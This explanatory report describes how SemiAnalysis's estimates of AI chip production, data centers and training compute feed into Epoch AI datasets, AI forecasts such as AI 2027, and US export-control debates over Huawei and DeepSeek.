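# How SemiAnalysis figures are used in AI policy, forecasting and compute governance

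## What does SemiAnalysis publish, and why do policy researchers use it?

SemiAnalysis is a commercial research and consulting firm that estimates how many AI chips the world makes, who buys them, what they cost and where they run. Dylan Patel founded it in 2020. It sells mainly to technology companies and investors, which could bias its estimates. AI policy researchers also use its figures because the companies that design and buy AI chips publish little about how many they sell or buy. The figures appear in forecasts of AI progress and in debates over export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips, memory and chipmaking equipment, chiefly to China.

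In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Patel describes how he founded the firm. He had moderated online hardware forums from the age of twelve and had worked for two years as a quantitative analyst at a small risk firm. Then an opponent in an online argument revealed the name behind his anonymous account, and after about three weeks of silence he started posting under his own name. On his 24th birthday he published two posts on a new blog, SemiAnalysis, and consulting work followed. By the time of the interview the firm had 90 people, including many engineers and many former hedge fund staff. When the interviewer brought up a rumor that revenue had passed $100 million, Patel neither confirmed nor denied it.

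SemiAnalysis now covers chip factories and their equipment, memory, AI chips, networking, data centers, electricity and the finances of the AI labs, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

### The missing numbers

Compute governance, the use of control over AI chips and computing power to steer how AI develops, depends on knowing how many chips there are. A government can't tell whether an export rule works without knowing how many chips the targeted country can still buy or make. Forecasters also need to know how much computing power exists today to estimate how much a lab will have in two years.

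Public data on AI supercomputers is limited. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of known AI supercomputers that covers an estimated 10–20% of existing capacity. That percentage depends on outside estimates of chip production and sales, since nobody publishes the total.

Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI trends, has tried to use public evidence to estimate how many chips have been sold. The *Methodology* for its chip sales data describes what each company discloses. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter ($102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025) but does not consistently break it down by chip. Epoch AI therefore divides revenue by an estimated average price, so its chip count depends heavily on that price. It estimates that Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and its update,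 the H200) brought in about $126 billion through October 2025, excluding the versions made for China. That is 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000.

Google does not disclose how many of its own AI chips, called TPUs, it has. Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. It estimates Google's share of that revenue and divides it by an estimated chip price. Amazon's one useful disclosure came in February 2026, when it told investors that it had more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. A month earlier, Epoch AI had put the total at about 2.5 million, based on what it knew about Amazon's largest data centers. It recorded the correction in its *Changelog* in March. For Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, Epoch AI combines estimates from outside analysts, including SemiAnalysis.

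SemiAnalysis approaches the same question from the production side. It estimates how many wafers a manufacturer processes for each chip design, how much memory goes with them and how many finished chips result. Readers need to know the steps involved to follow such an estimate or a dispute over one.

### From die to data center

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. It prints circuits onto twelve-inch silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. One wafer gives dozens of usable AI dies, depending on the size of the die and the yield, which is the share of dies that work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data cites analyst estimates that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC holds roughly 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced wafers. TSMC reports revenue for each generation of its process but not wafer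 counts, so the counts again have to be estimated by dividing revenue by the price per wafer. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometer wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which at about $20,000 a wafer is roughly 400,000 wafers.

To run large AI models, a die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. HBM comes from a separate set of suppliers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so a chip designer can have plenty of dies and still be short of finished chips. Micron has put the whole HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

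The next step, packaging, joins the dies and the memory. TSMC's process, called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), mounts one or more dies and several HBM stacks on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the wiring between them, and attaches the assembly to a base. If packaging fails, both the dies and the memory can be lost. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI uses industry reports, which put it at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

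The packaging line produces a finished chip, which the industry calls an accelerator or, in Nvidia's case, a GPU. Manufacturers then build chips into servers, and operators install the servers in data centers. Epoch AI assumes that the foundry finishes a die about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. A chip sold in April has therefore usually used packaging capacity in the first quarter. An analyst who counts packaging and another who counts sales will get different totals for the same three months, even if both count correctly.

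Finished chips can also sit in a warehouse. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once exports were approved. Those chips count as produced but not as sold. Delivered chips may also not be switched on right away.

Chip totals also depend on what is counted as one chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell-generation GPUs outside China. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell package holds two, so Nvidia had shipped three million GPUs in the usual sense of the word. By Huang's method, Nvidia's NVL72 server rack, named for its 72 GPUs, holds 144.

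Even an agreed count says little about computing power, since one chip may do several times the work of another. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the following formula, with speed measured as the peak number of 8-bit operations per second:

H100e = number of chips × (speed of the chip ÷ speed of an Nvidia H100)

Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Amazon's Trainium2 is slower. It takes about one and a half of them to equal one H100e, so Amazon's 1.4 million chips equal more than 900,000 H100e. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

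The unit is based on manufacturers' specifications, which chips often fall short of in real use. It also doesn't account for memory, although an H200 has 141 gigabytes and an H100 has 80. It is probably good enough for estimating the size of a country's or company's stock of chips, but it can mislead when used to compare two particular chips.

### Free articles, paid articles and institutional models

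SemiAnalysis publishes mainly through its newsletter, which it said in August 2026 had more than 284,000 monthly readers. New long articles appear about every two weeks. The newsletter has a free tier, and paying subscribers get the full text of every article. LongPort's *Both Analyst and Investor* gives the price as $500 a year. The firm also releases some work to everyone, including InferenceX, an open-source benchmark of how fast different chips run AI models.

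Patel also shares estimates for free in interviews. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), he said that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. A figure like that can spread widely without a written source to support it.

SemiAnalysis also offers Core Research, a weekly service for investors that sits a tier above the newsletter. Separately, it sells what it calls industry models, which are detailed datasets and forecasts delivered as Excel workbooks and online dashboards. Policy papers often cite these models second hand. There were fourteen in August 2026, and a newsletter subscription includes none of them. SemiAnalysis says they are available only to institutional customers, and it publishes no price list. Buyers tell the sales team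 what decision the data should inform and then receive an offer. Users include government agencies, cloud companies, chipmakers and investors.

Two of these institutional models matter most for policy.

The Accelerator & HBM Model counts chips, with quarterly figures from 2021 and forecasts to 2030. It covers each product's shipments, average prices and specifications, along with wafer and packaging orders, HBM supply, and the stock of chips that each large customer owns. An earlier description, SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model*, lists more than 60 customers and many products, including the Ascend 910B and 910C, Huawei's main AI chips in 2024 and 2025. According to that description, the model has separate figures for the chips a company could make from the capacity it has ordered and the chips it shipped. The two sets of figures can support different conclusions about how much an export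 rule has hurt China.

The Datacenter Industry Model tracks datacenter sites and their electricity. Its main measure is critical IT power, the power available to the computing equipment itself. By late 2026 it covered more than 6,000 sites and 200 companies, with data from 2017 and forecasts to 2032. According to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, it also splits OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity, building by building, into training new models and running existing ones, and compares the megawatts each operator promised with the megawatts it delivered. The model also includes chip shipments, so the firm can check whether a company has bought more chips than it can power.

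A companion model covers more than a thousand data center buildings in mainland China. The firm acknowledges that it probably misses projects under 30 megawatts, facilities that government bodies run for themselves, and very early announcements.

SemiAnalysis's free and paid tiers depend on each other. A 2026 newsletter article disputed a widely repeated Sightline Climate estimate that only about 5 of the roughly 12 gigawatts of US data center capacity due that year were under construction. SemiAnalysis replied that the two largest builders alone had more than that under construction. It cited its data center model and a system trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images, and referred readers to the model for the full information. Most readers of the article don't have access to the model, which limits how far they can check the claim.

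### How the firm gathers its data

SemiAnalysis describes the evidence it uses at each stage of a data center's development. Property records and permits show that someone is assembling land. Satellite images then show when builders clear the ground and put up steel, and software detects these changes by comparing successive images. Once the building has a roof, the size of its cooling plant and generator yard indicates its intended capacity. Utility filings and power data, some of it obtained through freedom-of-information requests, show when electricity arrives.

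These methods aren't secret, and others use them too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its own data center research explains the reasoning more fully. Free, low-resolution satellite images are enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were finished. Sharper images let an analyst count the cooling units and the fans on each. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, so the analyst can use the cooling equipment to estimate roughly how much power the computers inside can draw.

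For chips, SemiAnalysis says it relies on analyst networks across the industry, attendance at more than 40 conferences a year and a laboratory that takes new hardware apart. It says its foundry model also uses company filings, customs data and calculations of how many wafers a factory's machines can process. Much of the rest comes from conversation. Patel told Sequoia Capital that at specialist conferences "you just ask people and you build contacts and you learn", for instance, that one company supplies another although neither has said so publicly, or how much of a certain chemical a machine uses. This is ordinary practice for an industry analyst and probably the reason the firm knows things that aren't in filings. But outsiders can't check these conversations the way they can recount cooling fans in a satellite image.

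### Other sources a researcher can turn to

Company filings are the most reliable source, but they mostly report money rather than numbers of chips. Market research companies such as Omdia and TrendForce sell and publish chip counts, often without enough detail to reconcile them with other counts. For example, Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own chips in 2024, but Epoch AI could not tell how many of those were Trainium2. Estimates from the investment research firm Bernstein usually reach the public as a line in a news story. Press reports can differ by a factor of two. For Huawei's 910B in 2024, the Financial Times reported 200,000 units, while both Bernstein and SemiAnalysis estimated 450,000. Governments rarely publish figures and seldom define the terms they use. The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025 was far below everyone else's,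 perhaps because it covered only chips made entirely inside China.

Policy researchers sometimes use SemiAnalysis figures because they can find no others. When Epoch AI looked for estimates of how many 910Cs Huawei made in 2024, it found only one, SemiAnalysis's figure of about 50,000.

Epoch AI's data is the nearest thing to a free substitute for SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* described public data on AI computing capacity as fragmented and incomplete, and estimated the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100e. Anyone may reuse the data with credit. Epoch AI publishes the code for its Nvidia, AMD and Google estimates and gives ranges where it can, with the top typically about twice the bottom. It also maps large data centers from satellite images and permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth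 with Satellite Imagery* presents that open map and SemiAnalysis's commercial model as two uses of the same kind of evidence. Epoch AI's chip data is less independent of SemiAnalysis, because it takes some of its Nvidia prices, the growth rate of Amazon's production and much of its Huawei count from SemiAnalysis.

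## How do Epoch AI and AI forecasters use its figures?

Epoch AI and the forecasters who build on its data use SemiAnalysis figures in different ways, so a mistake by the firm would matter more in some cases than in others. Sometimes an author cites the firm for a particular number, or takes a figure from Epoch AI that relied on the firm. Sometimes two estimates agree although neither uses the other, but they can check each other only if they don't share a source.

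### Amazon's Trainium2 chips

Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis directly in its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI reached its first count, which Amazon's disclosure later showed to be too high.

They started with two data center campuses that Amazon runs for Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Canton, Mississippi. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested about 1 million Trainium2 chips in New Carlisle and 300,000 in Canton. It was harder to estimate how many chips Amazon had elsewhere.

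Part of the answer came from SemiAnalysis, which had estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, before these campuses opened, was about 15% of its capacity at the end of the year. Anthropic therefore had chips at other sites, and the total number of Trainium2 chips had to be above 1.3 million. SemiAnalysis had also reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium2 and needed much more than Amazon did for its own services, which made a total of 4 million or more unlikely. Morgan Stanley, working from TSMC's packaging allocations, had forecast production of 1.1–1.4 million for 2025. You and colleagues settled on 2–3 million, with a best guess of 2.5 million, which put about half of all Trainium2 chips at the two campuses.

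Next they divided the total by year, and for this they relied mainly on the firm. SemiAnalysis doesn't publish its absolute Trainium counts, but it had published a chart of relative production. Epoch AI's researchers measured the bars in the image and found that Amazon's suppliers made about four times as many Trainium2 chips in 2025 as in 2024. One chip in five therefore dated from 2024:

2.5 million × 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 500,000

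The other 2 million chips were from 2025. The same chart showed production growing by 12% a quarter in 2025 and by about 25% a quarter over the two years. At those rates, 780,000 to 890,000 of the chips would have come from the first half of the year. You et al. chose about 850,000 because the two campuses alone had 750,000 by mid-year.

Most of the error in the total seems to have come from Epoch AI's own assumptions. Epoch AI now estimates that the two campuses had a little over 1 million chips at the end of 2025, nearly three quarters of the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed. In the first version, Epoch AI had assumed that the campuses had half of the total.

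Epoch AI still uses SemiAnalysis's chart to divide the total of 1.4 million chips by period. The chart puts one fifth of them, or 280,000, in 2024, so Epoch now estimates about 300,000 chips for 2024, 450,000 for the first half of 2025 and 650,000 for the second. Its 2024 count fell by about 40%, although SemiAnalysis's growth ratio stayed the same. Amazon's disclosure can't be used to check that ratio because it gave no split by year. The chart also counts chips when they leave packaging, some time before Amazon installs them.

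The firm's chart is less useful for Amazon's older chips. It implies that Amazon's suppliers made about 200,000 of them in 2024, while Omdia's total implies about a million. Epoch AI keeps both numbers as the ends of a range. It can accept such a wide range because the older chips are so weak that even a million would make up only about a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's own chips.

Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis as one of several sources on price in its count of Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that a server rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs cost $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU. The bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of that price covers networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately, so Epoch AI assumes $33,000–42,000 per GPU. Epoch AI estimates about 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, fewer than the 3 million that Nvidia's chief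 executive disclosed. It lists an overestimated price as one possible reason for the gap.

### GPT-4's training compute

SemiAnalysis probably also supplied the most widely used estimate of GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI has never published the number. In July 2023, Patel and Wong wrote in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that they had gathered information on the model "from many sources", which they did not identify. The training figures are behind the article's paywall, but summaries of them spread online, and the firm later repeated the main ones in a free article.

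When a developer doesn't report its training compute, Epoch AI can estimate it from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, typically 30–50% in a large training run. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, which can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The summaries gave about 25,000 chips, 90 to 100 days and a utilization of 32–36%. The middle values give:

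25,000 × 8.2 million seconds × 312 trillion × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations

The low and high ends of the ranges give 1.9 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25.

In its free article, SemiAnalysis gives a total of about 2.15 × 10^25 and the same 90 to 100 days, but only about 20,000 chips. Utilization would then have to be about 42%. It is odd that the chip count differs by a fifth while the total is the same, and the firm may have calculated the total another way. A copy of the summary on *GPT 4*, a page of the website LifeArchitect, points to one possibility. According to that copy, GPT-4 uses about 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token, or fragment of text, and OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

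6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations

The two calculations agree closely. But both use inputs from the same report, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

Epoch AI's database has almost the same number, listing GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 operations and labeling the estimate low-precision. Epoch AI says it based the estimate on the hardware and the length of training, which it knew from "secondhand reporting", but its explanation of the method doesn't name the reporter. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, uses Epoch AI's record and gives the duration as 90 to 100 days, the same range as SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis is probably the source of the reporting, though the matching range doesn't prove it.

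Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of an estimate that typically counts as "speculative", meaning the true value could be about 31 times higher or lower. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said the database as a whole involves "a lot of guesswork" and "detective work" in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), an interview on the AXRP podcast.

People who repeat the numbers tend to leave out these warnings. A survey of AI in geophysics, *On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics* (2025), lists GPT-4 at 25,000 A100s, 95 days and 57 million GPU-hours. The GPU-hours figure is the product of the other two, at 24 hours a day. The survey credits "Thompson 2024", probably Alan Thompson, who runs LifeArchitect. The table gives geophysicists no reason to suspect that the GPU count and training time may come from unnamed sources in a trade newsletter.

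Forecasters also use GPT-4 as a unit of measurement. Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* converts its range for the number of chips available by 2030 into training runs 5,000 to 300,000 times larger than GPT-4's. If GPT-4 took twice as much computation as Epoch AI thinks, these multiples would be half as large, but the projected number of operations would not change.

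The estimate is also relevant to the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, and places extra obligations on developers of such models. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is about twice that threshold. The speculative range includes values above and below the threshold, but GPT-4 would fall below it only if the firm's total were more than double the true value.

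Smaller errors in the GPT-4 estimate matter when Epoch AI uses it to estimate another model's compute. Inflection-2.5's developers said they had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold, but it would be exactly at the threshold if GPT-4 had taken 2.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI recorded 10^25 for Inflection-2.5 because the developers had reported that much for the previous version and the new one performed better. In 2025 it counted 33 models at or above the threshold and another 22 that it could not rule out.

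Such counts help outsiders judge how many models a threshold covers. Epoch AI has projected that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. Developers have their own training records and must notify the European Commission when they cross the EU threshold, so the estimates don't decide any model's legal status.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. How fast that could happen depends partly on how many chips are available to run those systems. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimated that the world had about 10 million H100e in March 2025 and would have 100 million by the end of 2027.

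Dean multiplies two annual growth factors, 1.35 for the work chips do per unit of silicon area and 1.65 for the area manufacturers produce. The product is about 2.2, which Dean rounds to 2.25. At that rate, the stock grows a little more than ninefold in two and three quarter years. Dean also expects AI-assisted chip design to add slightly to efficiency in 2027.

The 1.35 figure is a historical trend from Epoch AI, which Dean checks against Nvidia's plans. The chip expected to be standard in 2027 should be about six times as fast as the H100 and have 2.4 times as much silicon. Efficiency would therefore rise 2.5-fold over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year.

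To get the 1.65, Dean treats packaging and HBM as the limits on production, rather than wafers, since AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's capacity on its two most advanced processes in 2023. Suppliers had reportedly expanded both packaging and HBM about 2.5-fold in 2024 and were planning for growth of about 1.6-fold a year. Dean expects them to beat those plans and double output each year, then divides that growth factor of 2 by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package and need taller memory stacks.

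| Year | Silicon area produced (in H100-sized chips) | Performance per area (H100 = 1) | Output (H100e) | Total stock (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 0.9 | 5 million | 8.5 million |
| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million | 18 million |
| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million | 40 million |
| 2027 | 25 million | 2.4 | 60 million | 100 million |

Dean credits Epoch AI, Omdia and company statements, and never names SemiAnalysis in the text. Some inputs have no named source. For example, the growth of packaging capacity is only "reported", and a footnote attributes Nvidia's 2024 shipments to "this source". Some of these numbers could have come from SemiAnalysis, but the text doesn't show that they did. Dean also notes that the estimates of how many chips each large company held at the start of 2024 fall in the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, but this isn't evidence that they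 rely on SemiAnalysis.

Dean's forecast probably draws on SemiAnalysis indirectly, through the estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Dean takes this as 2 × 10^25 operations and expects runs a thousand times larger, at 2 × 10^28, by early 2027. To guess the size of the resulting model, Dean multiplies the estimated 200 billion active parameters of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, by the square root of a thousand, which gives about 6 trillion, and rounds up to 10 trillion. An error of a factor of two in the GPT-4 figure would change the result by a factor of only 1.4, less than the rounding does.

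The size of the chip stock matters much more. Dean expects the leading AI company to have 15–20% of the world's computing power by the end of 2027 and to use 6% of its share to run AI researchers. That would be enough for about a million copies working at 50 times human speed. With half as many chips, the company could run only half as many copies at that speed.

In its first year, 2025, Dean's forecast was close to Epoch AI's estimates. Dean forecast sales of 11 million H100e that year and a total of 18 million. Epoch AI estimates that the companies it covers sold more than 10 million, bringing the total to about 20 million. SemiAnalysis figures affect this comparison slightly, through Epoch AI's prices for Nvidia chips and its counts for Amazon and Huawei, but Amazon's Trainium2 and Huawei's chips make up only about an eighth of the 2025 total.

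### Europe 2031

Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in the AI race, reuses Dean's work. Its *Compute Forecast* measures computing power by the electricity it uses, and starts from an AI Futures Project projection of 435 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The *Compute Forecast* predicts slower growth, in line with newer AI Futures Project work that was still unpublished. It projects that annual growth will fall from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The total would reach about 370 gigawatts by 2031, up from 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026.

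They cite Dylan Patel by name when they test whether that much is possible. Building on his estimate, they assume about 700 EUV machines by 2031, enough in theory to make chips drawing 780–870 gigawatts from 2026 onward. If half of that capacity went to AI, the limit would be 390–430 gigawatts, and the forecast would fit within it. At 40%, the limit would be about 310–350 gigawatts, and the forecast would barely fit even with the existing 30 gigawatts included. The result depends on their assumption about AI's share as well as on Patel's estimate. They use his estimate only as a ceiling, so a higher one would not change the forecast.

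Europe 2031 also depends on SemiAnalysis indirectly, because it takes China's current share of the world's AI computing power from Epoch AI, whose count of Huawei chips draws on the firm's work. That share is about 11% measured in gigawatts but about 5% measured in H100 equivalents, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Any error in the Huawei count would affect both figures.

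## How have its figures entered export-control debates and Congress?

Huawei's capacity to make chips is also central to the debate over US export controls. A ban on Nvidia's chips keeps China short of computing power if Huawei can't supply the country's AI companies on its own, but if it can, Nvidia loses sales and the United States gains little. In 2025, SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output at four times the number a US official had given Congress.

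### Huawei's output in 2025

Lawmakers were worried that China was gaining ground in advanced chips. Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, told a hearing on June 12, 2025, that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He also warned against "a false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly.

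In September, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated 805,000 Ascend chips for the year, 653,000 of them 910Cs, and called the reported figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark".

Huawei could make that many, they explained, because it had stockpiled foreign parts. It had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. The firm expected these to run out by mid-2026, but by then SMIC, China's leading foundry, would have enough capacity to take over. Memory was the scarcer part. The US government announced controls on advanced HBM on December 2, 2024, but full compliance wasn't due until December 31, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the gap. By the firm's count, China acquired 13 million stacks in all, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. A 910C needs eight:

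13 million stacks ÷ 8 stacks per chip ≈ 1.6 million 910Cs

SemiAnalysis expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Huawei would then depend on CXMT, China's main memory maker, which the firm thought could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 910C chips, the low end of the firm's range of 250,000–300,000. The firm estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million with enough memory.

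The totals don't quite match. If every Ascend that Huawei made in 2024 and 2025 took eight stacks, the firm's counts of 507,000 and 805,000 chips would account for 10.5 million stacks. The remaining 2.5 million would be enough for about 300,000 more 910Cs. Other Chinese chip designers may have used some of them, and packaging failures may have destroyed others. The date when the memory runs out depends on that remainder, so it is less certain than the firm's forecast suggests.

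Epoch AI had to choose among several estimates for its own count:

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | no split | no split | 200,000 |
| Bloomberg | no figure | about 300,000 | no figure |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 |

You et al. preferred SemiAnalysis's estimate for the 910C because it was far more detailed, because they thought the firm knew more about semiconductors, and because the other analysts' numbers had appeared only in press reports. Those are fair reasons, though a detailed estimate can still be wrong. They estimated 530,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. At the same conversion rates, Bernstein's count would come to about 390,000 H100e, which is below that range. The range therefore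 allows for modest errors in SemiAnalysis's count, but not for an error large enough to make Bernstein's count correct.

Epoch AI suggests that Commerce counted only all-Chinese chips. That would explain much of the gap, but a strict count should have been well below 200,000, since CXMT had shipped little HBM by September 2025. Kessler may instead have meant chips with Chinese-made dies, whatever memory they used.

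### A forecast for the wrong year

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor. Chris McGuire replied in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, that Huawei was falling further behind and that the controls should stay.

McGuire wrote that, according to SemiAnalysis, Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000–300,000 chips for lack of HBM. The firm's September estimate for 2025 was 805,000 chips. Its estimate of 250,000–300,000 was for 2026 and assumed that Huawei would have only Chinese-made memory. McGuire probably mistook the 2026 forecast for a 2025 one. The mistake is easy to make because Patel and colleagues give several numbers for 2025. They first say Huawei will be able to make "millions"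 of chips, then that SMIC will make enough dies for about 1.5 million, then that Huawei would finish 1.175 million if memory were no obstacle. McGuire's article still had the error in July 2026.

The same article describes 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published a slightly higher number three months earlier.

The mistake did little to weaken the argument. McGuire's high case assumed 800,000 910Cs in 2025, which gave Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power output. The median case, with 400,000, gave under 3%. For 2026, the median and high cases assumed 1 million and 2 million Huawei chips, far more than SemiAnalysis expected. Reading the firm correctly would have raised the 2025 figure and lowered the 2026 one, making Huawei look weaker in the year when the H200 sales were to begin. In a statement published by the Hudson Institute,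 David Feith put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips and Nvidia's at 6.89 million, which puts Huawei at roughly 1–2% of Nvidia.

Huawei's output matters more to McGuire's estimate of what the H200 sales would add. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Those imports matter more to China if Huawei makes fewer chips, so McGuire used the high case for Huawei's output to avoid exaggerating their effect.

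McGuire and SemiAnalysis also disagree about where Huawei gets its dies. McGuire thinks TSMC, rather than SMIC, may have made most or even all of the dies in the 910B and 910C. If so, Huawei would run short of dies once it used up its TSMC stock, however much memory it could get. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC can make plenty. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) gives some support to this view in *DeepSeek*, his 2025 testimony to a House Science subcommittee. He reported that SMIC expected to reach 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis later gave 45,000 as a conservative estimate. But SMIC may not be able to turn that capacity into working Ascend dies, which are large and hard to make without defects.

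### DeepSeek's chips

Allen also cited a SemiAnalysis estimate in his testimony to Congress about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek had reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At $2 an hour, that is about $5.6 million. Many commentators concluded that export controls had failed, or that AI no longer needed huge numbers of advanced chips.

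On January 31, 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) responded in *DeepSeek Debates* that the $5.6 million covered only the final training run. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs, which it shared with High-Flyer, and said that, contrary to some claims, these were not all H100s. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million, and referred readers to the firm's Accelerator Model. OODA Loop's early summary of the article, also titled *DeepSeek Debates*, gives $1.3 billion for the servers, so the firm probably revised that figure after publication.

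The firm's estimate and DeepSeek's reported cost can both be right. With 10,000 H800s, the number SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had, the V3 run would take about 12 days:

2.788 million GPU-hours ÷ 10,000 GPUs ≈ 279 hours

A company can own far more hardware than one training run needs and use the rest for experiments, serving customers or, in High-Flyer's case, trading.

Allen first repeated the estimate in a March 2025 CSIS report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The report gives a figure of $1.63 billion for the servers and breaks the chips down by type. Allen worded the estimate more strongly than SemiAnalysis did, writing that the firm "has evidence" that DeepSeek and High-Flyer have "at least" these numbers of chips. He used the same words in his House testimony. But in both he also said that the firm was citing anonymous industry sources,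 a warning that some later accounts omitted.

In April the House Select Committee on China published a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. According to Claims Journal (2025), the committee said DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors and credited SemiAnalysis for the figure. Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* lists the types as H100, H20, A100 and H800. The same four types appear in Allen's breakdown, which also adds up to 60,000. The committee's higher number is therefore probably SemiAnalysis's figure of 50,000 Hopper chips plus 10,000 older A100s.

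| Chip | Number | When Nvidia could legally sell it to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | until 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | never |

The committee was accusing DeepSeek of getting around export controls, so it matters when each chip was bought and when it was restricted. ML Strategies, a government relations firm, quotes the committee's report as saying that DeepSeek reportedly uses tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted from export to the PRC". The chips were all restricted by April 2025, when the Commerce Department had just added the H20. But High-Flyer bought its A100s in 2021, before any restrictions, and DeepSeek could have bought its H800s and H20s legally. By SemiAnalysis's figures, only the H100s, a sixth of the total, must have reached DeepSeek in breach of the rules.

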